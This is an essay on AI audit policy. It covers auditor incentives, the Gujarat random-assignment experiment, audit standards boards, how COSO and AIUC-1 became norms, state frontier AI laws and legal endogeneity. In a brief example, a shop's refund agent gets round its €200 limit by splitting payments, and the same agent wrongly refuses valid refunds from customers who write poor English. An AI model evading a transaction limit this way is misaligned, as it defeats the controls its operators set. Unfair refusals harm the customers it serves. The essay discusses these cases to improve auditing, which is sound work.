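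### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The American laws and proposals have fairly detailed rules about money. For the yearly compliance audit, the FRONTIER Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. The audit report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the 2025 version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

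Job restrictions matter in a field as small as frontier evaluation, where staff move between developers and evaluators. But they also keep out people who have recently worked at a developer and so know where to look for problems.

Under all of these rules, the developer still chooses its auditor. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year, and the auditor expects to keep the job for another five years. A harsh report doesn't affect this year's fee, so the contract satisfies the FRONTIER Act. But if the developer then hires another auditor because of the report, the first one loses $5 million in future fees. Other auditors will have noticed that X replaced the only firm that had given it negative conclusions on systemic risk under the EU's Digital Services Act, whatever X's reasons were.

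### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. The state already required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

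The researchers took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to pay for real measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of about a fifth of the readings and measured again.
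- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Independent teams measured the actual pollution at factories in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when about 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, as they would if auditors wrote down whatever number would pass. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters cut theirs.

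Some auditors worked for factories in both groups, and they reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one. They already knew how to measure pollution, so the problem was their incentives.

The experiment made all the changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might do little without the repeat measurements, and a higher fee might have helped even if factories had still chosen their auditors. Still, the regulator thought the results were good enough to adopt random assignment in 2015.

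### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face the same temptation as the auditors in Gujarat, because clients can replace them and outsiders rarely see the evidence. In a similar scheme for AI, developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would assign and pay the auditors. Illinois already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law, so it would mainly need to extend those fees to the audits. Brundage and colleagues put the lowest price of a level 2 audit at $1 million. At that price, assessing six developers twice a year would cost $12 million a year, which the companies could easily afford.

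The small number of frontier developers is a bigger problem than the money. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, there was an 89% chance that the engineers would recheck at least one of them. At the same rate, an IVO that files two reports a year on a single developer would have a 36% chance of a recheck. Regulators would have to repeat a much larger share of frontier assessments, perhaps all the important ones. Random assignment is also less useful when only three or four organisations can do the audits and some of them have ties to the developer in question.

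A more basic difference is that Gujarat had an agreed limit for particulates, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a meter to check it. A second team could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney, and a large gap between the two readings was good reason to doubt the first auditor. If one IVO thinks a model's safeguards are adequate and a second disagrees, the first may have been lenient, or the two may have used different tests or estimated the risk differently. Random assignment would remove the first auditor's reason to please the client, but the two could still disagree honestly.

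The bonus for accuracy could do harm. Where there is no true value to match, an auditor can earn the bonus only by predicting what the second auditor will say. The safest way to do that is to run the tests everybody else runs and avoid unusual findings. Auditors would then agree more often, but they might all miss the same danger.

A second team can check parts of an AI audit by running the same test on the same version of a model, counting the failures again, or confirming from the logs that a developer tested on the dates it gave. Most of the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit is work of this kind, so the Gujarat system would suit it better than it would suit the IVO's assessment of risk.

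For harder judgments, a regulator could create cases where it knows the right answer, as in Kaur's positive control, where testers work on a system with a known fault. The regulator might ask a developer to prepare several versions of a model, hide a fault in one, and give them all to the auditor without saying which one has the fault. An auditor who missed it could not explain the miss as a disagreement about risk. The method can test only for faults that somebody has thought of.

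The whole system would probably work best for more ordinary AI products, such as hiring tools. Hundreds of employers use them, New York's law already specifies the ratio to report, and the audits are cheap enough to repeat. Random assignment would also let a regulator find out which auditors are strict. If one auditor's clients have much better ratios than another's over 50 audits each, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the clients can't have caused the difference by choosing a lenient auditor. Ratios bunched just above 0.8 would be a warning sign, like the readings just below the limit in Gujarat, although employers who keep bad results to themselves could produce the same pattern.

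### A board to write the standards

Several proposals concern who should set the limits that auditors audit against, since better incentives won't supply them. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argue that publishing more standards could make matters worse, because AI changes quickly and auditors would face many inconsistent documents that nobody follows. They want a permanent board to develop and keep updating audit methods, with standards that cover the whole development process as well as the finished AI system. They point to aviation, nuclear power, medicines and accounting, where institutions both write and maintain the rules.

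Accounting shows why it matters who controls such a board. American accountants largely wrote their own auditing standards and reviewed one another's work until 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in response to the collapse of Enron and other scandals. Only two of its five members may be certified public accountants, and listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees. A board for AI would have more trouble finding independent members, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them or own shares in them.

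A board would reduce disagreement about methods fairly quickly. It could specify how many attempts testers should make, when to switch off a model's filters and how to report failures. Deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable would be harder, because that is a political question. The FRONTIER Act sets the acceptable level of risk in general terms and leaves the methods to each IVO, so a board would fit into it quite well. But California's legislators removed a commission of this kind from their bill, which suggests that the political obstacles are considerable.

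The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. It would help customers, who can't easily tell a competent auditor from an incompetent one, and small groups with rare skills, which may not be able to afford to compete. Central funding would also make auditors less dependent on their clients, as it did in Gujarat, provided clients no longer chose their auditors. Until a board or regulator sets a standard to accredit against, however, the clearinghouse could check auditors' qualifications, security and conflicts of interest, but not whether their verdicts are sound.

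### Checking the auditors' work

Rules for auditors, such as the eight conditions proposed by the Center for Democracy and Technology, do little unless someone checks whether auditors follow them. The PCAOB checks financial auditors by inspecting their files. It normally inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, examining whether the evidence in selected audits supported the auditor's opinion. Its staff reported that 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024 had at least one serious deficiency, down from 46% the year before. The staff choose many audits because those audits look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but 39% is still high for a profession with detailed standards and decades of practice.

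Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. Foreign accountants audit some companies listed in the United States, and some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect those accountants. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with those in countries that didn't. Auditors who could face an inspection were more likely to report that a client might go out of business or had serious weaknesses in its controls.

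Before standards exist, an inspector who doesn't know how many tests an audit needs can still see that the auditor planned 300 and ran 120, ignored a colleague's objection or accepted a company's figure without checking it. The FRONTIER Act makes this possible for IVOs, which must keep their reports and supporting material for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary or the Attorney General on request. For the yearly compliance audit, the Act gives officials the report but not the auditor's working papers.

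Somebody has to repeat an audit to show whether a different auditor would have reached the same verdict, because an inspection can't show this. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it, although a second opinion from the same people would be worth much less. The second team should also start without seeing the first team's conclusions, unlike the Comptroller's staff in New York, who knew they were checking the city's work.

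If the Under Secretary ordered even three or four blind repeat evaluations a year and published how far the results differed, those figures would be the first real measurements of how consistent frontier evaluators are. So few cases couldn't give a reliable rate of agreement, but they could show whether the teams disagreed about the tests, the company's evidence or how much risk to accept. The Under Secretary could then write a rule on the point in dispute.

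## How early audit practice becomes the norm

Auditors can start to work alike long before anybody writes a standard. Some practices become de facto norms, meaning that people treat them as required although no rule-making body adopted them. Some large audit firms now treat the European Contact Group's guidance on platforms under investigation this way, as auditors do with the four-fifths rule in New York's hiring audits. These norms matter more now because, from 2028, Illinois will require audits of frontier developers to follow "best practices", which may largely mean whatever auditors are doing by then.

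### From one firm's method to the law

Suppose an auditor of tutoring chatbots sends each one 300 dangerous requests and passes it if it gives no usable answer. This method could become a legal requirement in five steps:

1. The auditor publishes the method. It can still change the method alone, at the cost of rewriting a document and retesting perhaps a dozen clients.
2. Other auditors copy it. Designing a test might cost €200,000 and copying one €20,000. Copying also lowers the legal risk, because an auditor accused of negligence can point to others who do the same. Any firm can still use another method, but it has to pay for the design and explain the difference to clients and possibly to a court.
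3. Buyers and insurers ask for the method by name. Schools write it into contracts, and an insurer offers a discount to chatbots that pass. An auditor with a better test now has to persuade its clients' customers too, and a change means new contracts, policies and software.
4. A professional body adopts it. A committee can change it after a public consultation, which may take a year or more, and every firm then has to retrain its staff.
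5. A legislature writes it into law, or a court treats it as what competent auditors generally do. Changing it for everyone now takes a new law, a new regulation or a later judgment, and companies that have paid to meet the old rule may resist.

From the third step on, a poor method can survive even when everybody knows of a better one. Suppose a better test would save each chatbot company €5,000 a year by catching failures early, but a company that switched to it alone would lose €20,000 in sales to schools that want the old certificate. No company would then switch unless the others did too, so somebody with influence over the whole market has to set a date for the change.

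### How COSO became the usual criteria in the United States

The internal control framework that American auditors use went through most of these steps between 1992 and 2004. Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's accounts reliable, such as having one employee approve a payment and another make it. Congress has required listed companies to have them since 1977, but companies, accountants and regulators for years had no common definition of them.

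A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule in the Federal Register (2003) describes how a framework for internal control came into wider use. In 1985 five private organisations, including the accountants' institute AICPA, sponsored a commission on fraudulent financial reporting. The commission recommended that its sponsors develop a common reference point, and in 1992 their committee, known as COSO, published *Internal Control—Integrated Framework*. The framework divides internal control into five components: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. The AICPA put COSO's definition of internal control into its auditing standards in 1995, and two commenters told the SEC that bank regulators had adopted the definition from those standards.

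The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then required the managers of listed companies to assess their controls every year and auditors to report on the assessment. Both groups needed criteria for judging the controls. The SEC first proposed to take its definition of these controls from the AICPA's auditing standard, and 14 of the 25 commenters on that definition objected. Several of them, including PwC and committees of the American Bar Association, wanted the SEC to refer to COSO instead. They argued that the AICPA's text helped auditors plan an audit but gave managers no measure of whether their controls were effective.

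The SEC responded by setting conditions for an acceptable framework. According to FindLaw, a framework must be unbiased, allow consistent measurement, include all relevant factors and be relevant to the evaluation. Accountants already used similar tests to decide whether criteria were suitable. The law firm Perkins Coie adds that the framework must come from a body that followed due process, including wide distribution for public comment. The SEC endorsed COSO and gave Canadian guidance and Britain's Turnbull Report as other suitable examples. It didn't require COSO, because other frameworks existed abroad and new ones might appear in the United States.

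The SEC also changed what it took from COSO's framework. The framework covers a company's operations and legal compliance as well as its financial reporting, but the SEC kept only financial reporting. Companies had complained about the cost of assessing even those controls, and accountants had not traditionally tested the others. The SEC then added something close to a pass mark, which COSO's framework lacked. Managers may not call their controls effective if they have found even one material weakness.

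Hardly any American companies chose an alternative to COSO, probably for practical reasons. Auditors had worked with COSO's definition since 1995, and a company that chose the Canadian guidance would probably have paid its auditor to learn it. In 2004 the PCAOB based its first standard for internal-control audits on COSO because it expected most companies to use that framework. This gave companies another reason to use COSO, whether or not it was better than its rivals.

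COSO didn't replace its 1992 framework until 2013. FM magazine's *Newly released COSO framework a fresh look at internal control* notes that the original came out before mobile phones and email were common. COSO's chairman still called the original "fundamentally sound", and the new version kept its five components and set out 17 principles across them. The PCAOB replaced its 2004 audit standard within three years, after complaints that auditors were testing too many minor controls. As a public body with authority over the audit method, the PCAOB could correct it quickly, while the private owners of the criteria decided when to change them.

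COSO's long use is only weak evidence that its content was right, because a framework that calls for a company to assess its risks, without specifying how or how well, can stay in use through almost any change in technology. By July 2026 the Tennessee accountants' society TSCPA was discussing COSO guidance that applies the 2013 framework to generative AI.

### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's government got involved much earlier, while testing firms were still working out their methods. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot to test applications that organisations were already using. The foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* lists the pilot's aims, which include material for future testing standards and a viable market for assurance.

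AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare, and most were for the organisations' own staff. Deciding what to test took effort, since a mistake that is acceptable in a customer service chatbot may be unacceptable in a clinic. Most organisations were concerned about poor accuracy and robustness, breaches of the rules for their use, and unsafe content.

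The participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for unsafe content in applications that the public could use. Most built test data for the specific application, and many added attacks or simulations of unusual cases. People or AI models then judged the results. The foundation recommends using AI judges with caution. It also recommends examining an application's intermediate steps, because the final output may not show where an error began.

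AI Verify Foundation and IMDA released these findings on 29 May 2025, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. GovInsider's *Singapore releases starter kit with key insights on GenAI implementation* (2025) reports that the findings also went into a starter kit for testing. The foundation's *What's next?* describes the kit as voluntary guidelines, then open for consultation, on four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack.

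Hallucination and undesirable content roughly match two of the three concerns that organisations raised most often. The third, the rules for a particular use, isn't among the four risks, probably because banks and hospitals answer to different regulators. It makes sense for a general guide to keep what its users have in common, but if auditors treated the four risks as a complete list, they would stop asking about these rules, which many organisations in the pilot wanted to test.

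The kit was still easy to change in 2025, because IMDA could revise a voluntary draft after reading the comments. Changing it becomes harder as more work refers to it. The foundation planned to build the kit into its open-source testing software, and the pilot continued in July 2025 as a "sandbox" for further tests. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that the sandbox's eleven principles correspond to frameworks from NIST and ISO. This saves companies from doing the same work twice, but a change to one document may require changes to several others.

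Participants asked for testing standards and a scheme to accredit testers. One stated goal was for two testers of the same system to reach the same outcome. The pilot paired organisations with testers, so it wasn't designed to measure how often that happens.

### AIUC-1 and the accountants

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, has reached the fourth step in little more than a year. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that combines certification with insurance, launched the standard in July 2025. Co-founder Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified. According to Reinsurance News, AIUC says the cost and availability of its insurance depend directly on audit results.

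AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board on 22 July 2026, explains how certification works. Outside auditors accredited for AIUC-1 assess the controls on an agent, and AIUC tests the agent repeatedly. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first accredited auditor. The assurance firm LRQA has since become a partner, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November.

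Software is making the AIUC-1 standard easier to adopt and harder to replace. Drata, a compliance software company, announced built-in support for it in *New Framework Support*, a notice dated 18 July 2026. A customer can then store its evidence under AIUC-1's headings, but would have to re-sort it to use a different standard.

Insurance is giving companies a reason to ask for AIUC-1 certification. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company to get a policy backed by the certificate, after its agents underwent more than 5,000 simulated attacks. KPMG has had one of its own agents certified and is joining a consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape the standard. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but doesn't eliminate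 risk.

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA joined AIUC in offering the combination of SOC 2, AIUC-1 and quarterly retests that Desai described. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The AICPA has lent its name to AIUC-1, but AIUC still develops the standard and issues the certificates.

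The accountants could still take a different course. Ten days later, Umesh (2026) reported in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA is consulting on changes to the SOC 2 criteria. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Anyone who thinks accountants should have public criteria for AI agents, instead of relying on a private company's, can easily argue for them in a comment. Changing course would be harder once thousands of contracts specify the joint offering.

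AIUC's position in the market is the main reason for caution. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, whereas outside bodies accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies taking fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

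AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on the insurance if they certified carelessly. This is a better incentive than most auditors have, but it applies only to losses that lead to insurance claims. The online shop's refund agent described earlier wrongly refused valid refund requests from customers who wrote poor English. Those customers might never complain, so the insurer might never pay. AIUC also loses less from a bad certificate if other insurers carry part of the risk.

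AIUC's submission uses a refund agent as an example. The evidence includes transaction limits, records of the agent's actions and a test that attempts unauthorised ones. The shop's agent had a €200 limit but got round it by splitting payments. The shop could still have shown that the limit existed, so whether the agent passed would depend on whether anyone had thought to test for split payments.

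### Developers' safety frameworks become law

Publishing safety frameworks went from a voluntary practice among frontier developers to a legal requirement without first becoming a professional standard. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish similar frameworks. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish them, and New York and Illinois followed.

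Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the three laws share definitions, size thresholds and the requirement to publish a framework. The law firm considers them "a de facto national compliance standard" because a developer that operates nationwide will have to meet all three.

The legislators mostly specified which topics the frameworks must cover. Illinois lists ten, including risk thresholds, reviews before release, protection against theft and plans for responding to incidents. A developer must have thresholds but decides how high to set them. This preserves the main weakness of the voluntary frameworks, but it also keeps numbers that might soon have been out of date from being written into law.

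California's law lets industry practice keep shaping what is expected of developers, because they must describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If most developers started to report METR's time horizons, for example, a developer that omitted them might have to explain why, even though legislators had never voted on that metric.

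When the frameworks were voluntary, a company could restructure its own by rewriting a document. Changing the duties that the three states share now requires action by all three legislatures or a federal law. All three states accept compliance with a designated, substantially equivalent federal standard in place of their own requirements, but Illinois does so only if the federal standard requires outside audits at least as rigorous as those in its own law. A federal standard without audits therefore wouldn't release developers from the Illinois audit unless Congress also overrode the state's law.

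### Legal endogeneity

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory of legal endogeneity, which holds that the meaning of a law comes partly from inside the organisations it regulates. Her main example was employment discrimination law in the United States.

The process starts with a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't explain how employers could show they were complying. Personnel managers and lawyers advised employers to adopt anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, and often overstated how much these would protect them in court. As these measures spread, they came to look like a normal part of a fair workplace. Judges first mentioned them, then treated them as relevant evidence, and finally accepted them as signs of compliance without checking whether they worked.

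Supreme Court decisions show part of this change. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Court refused to hold that a grievance procedure by itself protected an employer from a harassment claim. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* (1998), the Court gave employers a defence in some cases if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures.

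Edelman and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time, especially when the plaintiffs had little power. The study doesn't prove that the deference was always wrong, because some of the procedures may have worked. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), a study of 708 workplaces, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found that making particular people responsible for diversity did most to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while training did little. A court is therefore mistaken if it accepts both as equally good evidence of fairness.

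The early stages of the theory fit AI well. EU law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content, and EY audited Facebook against Facebook's own definition of the word. Terzis and colleagues argue more broadly that once a law recognises certain firms as auditors, the power to settle open questions moves from politicians and researchers to those firms. They warn that the "standardising grip of traditional auditors" could crush more ambitious research methods.

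There is less evidence for the last stage, in which courts defer. No court appears to have accepted an AI audit certificate as proof that a company took reasonable care. The closest case is the federal ruling on DNA software described earlier, in which compliance with a forensic standard counted in favour of admitting the software's results. Legislators have gone further. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's AI framework or a similar one. NIST lets each organisation choose how much risk to accept, so the defence depends partly on a process the company designs.

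The theory fits safety frameworks less well. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a framework, so a court that checks for one is applying the law as written. The problem Edelman describes would arise if someone sued over a catastrophe and the court treated an audited framework as proof of reasonable care, without asking whether its thresholds were sensible. American courts can refuse to do this because they don't have to accept an industry's usual precautions as adequate.

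Outside criteria can also interrupt this process. The SEC accepted COSO's framework but added a rule about material weaknesses, and FTI could cite the European Commission's guidelines when it rejected Pornhub's reasons for not verifying ages. In both cases, a public body had decided something that companies would otherwise have decided for themselves.

### Whether early convergence is a good thing

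If auditors use the same method, customers can compare their verdicts. This matters for AI because much of the disagreement between auditors may come from differences in measurement, as it does among ESG rating agencies. Shared methods also cost less, which helps small developers. Desai warns that assurance could become too expensive for them and leave gaps in the market.

Standard-setters also benefit from early practice. By 2003 the SEC could ask companies and auditors how COSO's framework had worked over the previous eleven years, and their comments changed the SEC's rule. A committee that wrote an AI standard without such experience to draw on would have to guess which requirements were practical. But while standard-setters wait, careless auditors can undercut careful ones.

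The strongest objection is that auditors tend to agree first on what is easy to check. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in AIUC-1's safety and society categories. A company can write a policy on harmful output in an afternoon, while testing long conversations with distressed users might take weeks. If buyers ask only for the certificate, the company has little reason to pay for the longer test.

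Early convergence can also favour the firms that arrived first. AIUC and its accredited auditors already have the forms, software and trained staff, while an auditor with a different approach has to find customers whose buyers don't insist on AIUC-1. The consortium lets large corporate buyers influence the standard, but the people an agent serves, such as the shop's customers, have no obvious way to do the same.

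A method may also outlast the technology it was meant for. COSO's original framework lasted 21 years. At the pace METR has measured, time horizons grow about eighteenfold in the 15 months between AIUC-1's launch and the AICPA's offering. Quarterly retests show whether an agent still passes, but they don't help if the tests have become too easy. Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier audits could become a "checkbox exercise" or lag behind changes in the industry. They recommend a body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke auditors' accreditation. Two contributors to their paper work for AIUC.

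AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". Suppose 100 banks use AI agents, and each test method has a 20% chance of missing a particular fault. If all the banks use the same method, there is a 20% chance that they all miss the fault. If five independent methods cover 20 banks each, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. On average, 20 banks miss the fault in either case, but with five methods at least one group of banks will almost certainly find it and can warn the others.

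Early agreement seems most useful for vocabulary, record-keeping and disclosure. If auditors all report how many tests they ran, for example, they lose little by changing the reporting format later. Agreeing early on test sets and pass marks is riskier, because companies will build their products to meet them and they will quickly become outdated as models improve. Where a pass mark is necessary, an expiry date would force somebody to justify it again.

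### Signs of useful and premature convergence

| What to check | Useful convergence | Premature fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in use | Certified systems cause fewer or smaller losses than similar uncertified ones | Nobody publishes the comparison |
| Hidden faults | Auditors find most of the faults that a regulator plants | Auditors agree with one another but miss the planted faults |
| Age of the tests | Auditors replace a test when nearly every system passes it | The same test stays in use for years |
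| Other methods | Buyers accept an equivalent method | Contracts name a single certificate |
| Control of changes | Independent experts and affected people can force a review | The seller of the certificate decides alone |

The signs for AIUC-1 are mixed so far. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that institutions should be free to use an equivalent method, and it released a new version of its requirements on 15 July 2026. But it still controls both the standard and the certificates.

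A high pass rate may mean that the test is too easy, or that a good standard led companies to fix their systems before the audit. Planted faults help auditors tell which is true. If 95% of agents pass and auditors also catch nine out of ten planted faults, the agents have probably improved. If auditors catch only two out of ten, the test is probably too easy.

Losses are the most important sign of whether certification works, and insurers are well placed to measure them. Suppose 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones lead to a claim each year. An insurer would need about 1,140 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, so the lower claim rate could come from precautions they would have taken anyway. The insurer could reduce this problem by offering free certification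 to a random half of its uncertified customers and comparing the two halves' claims a year later.
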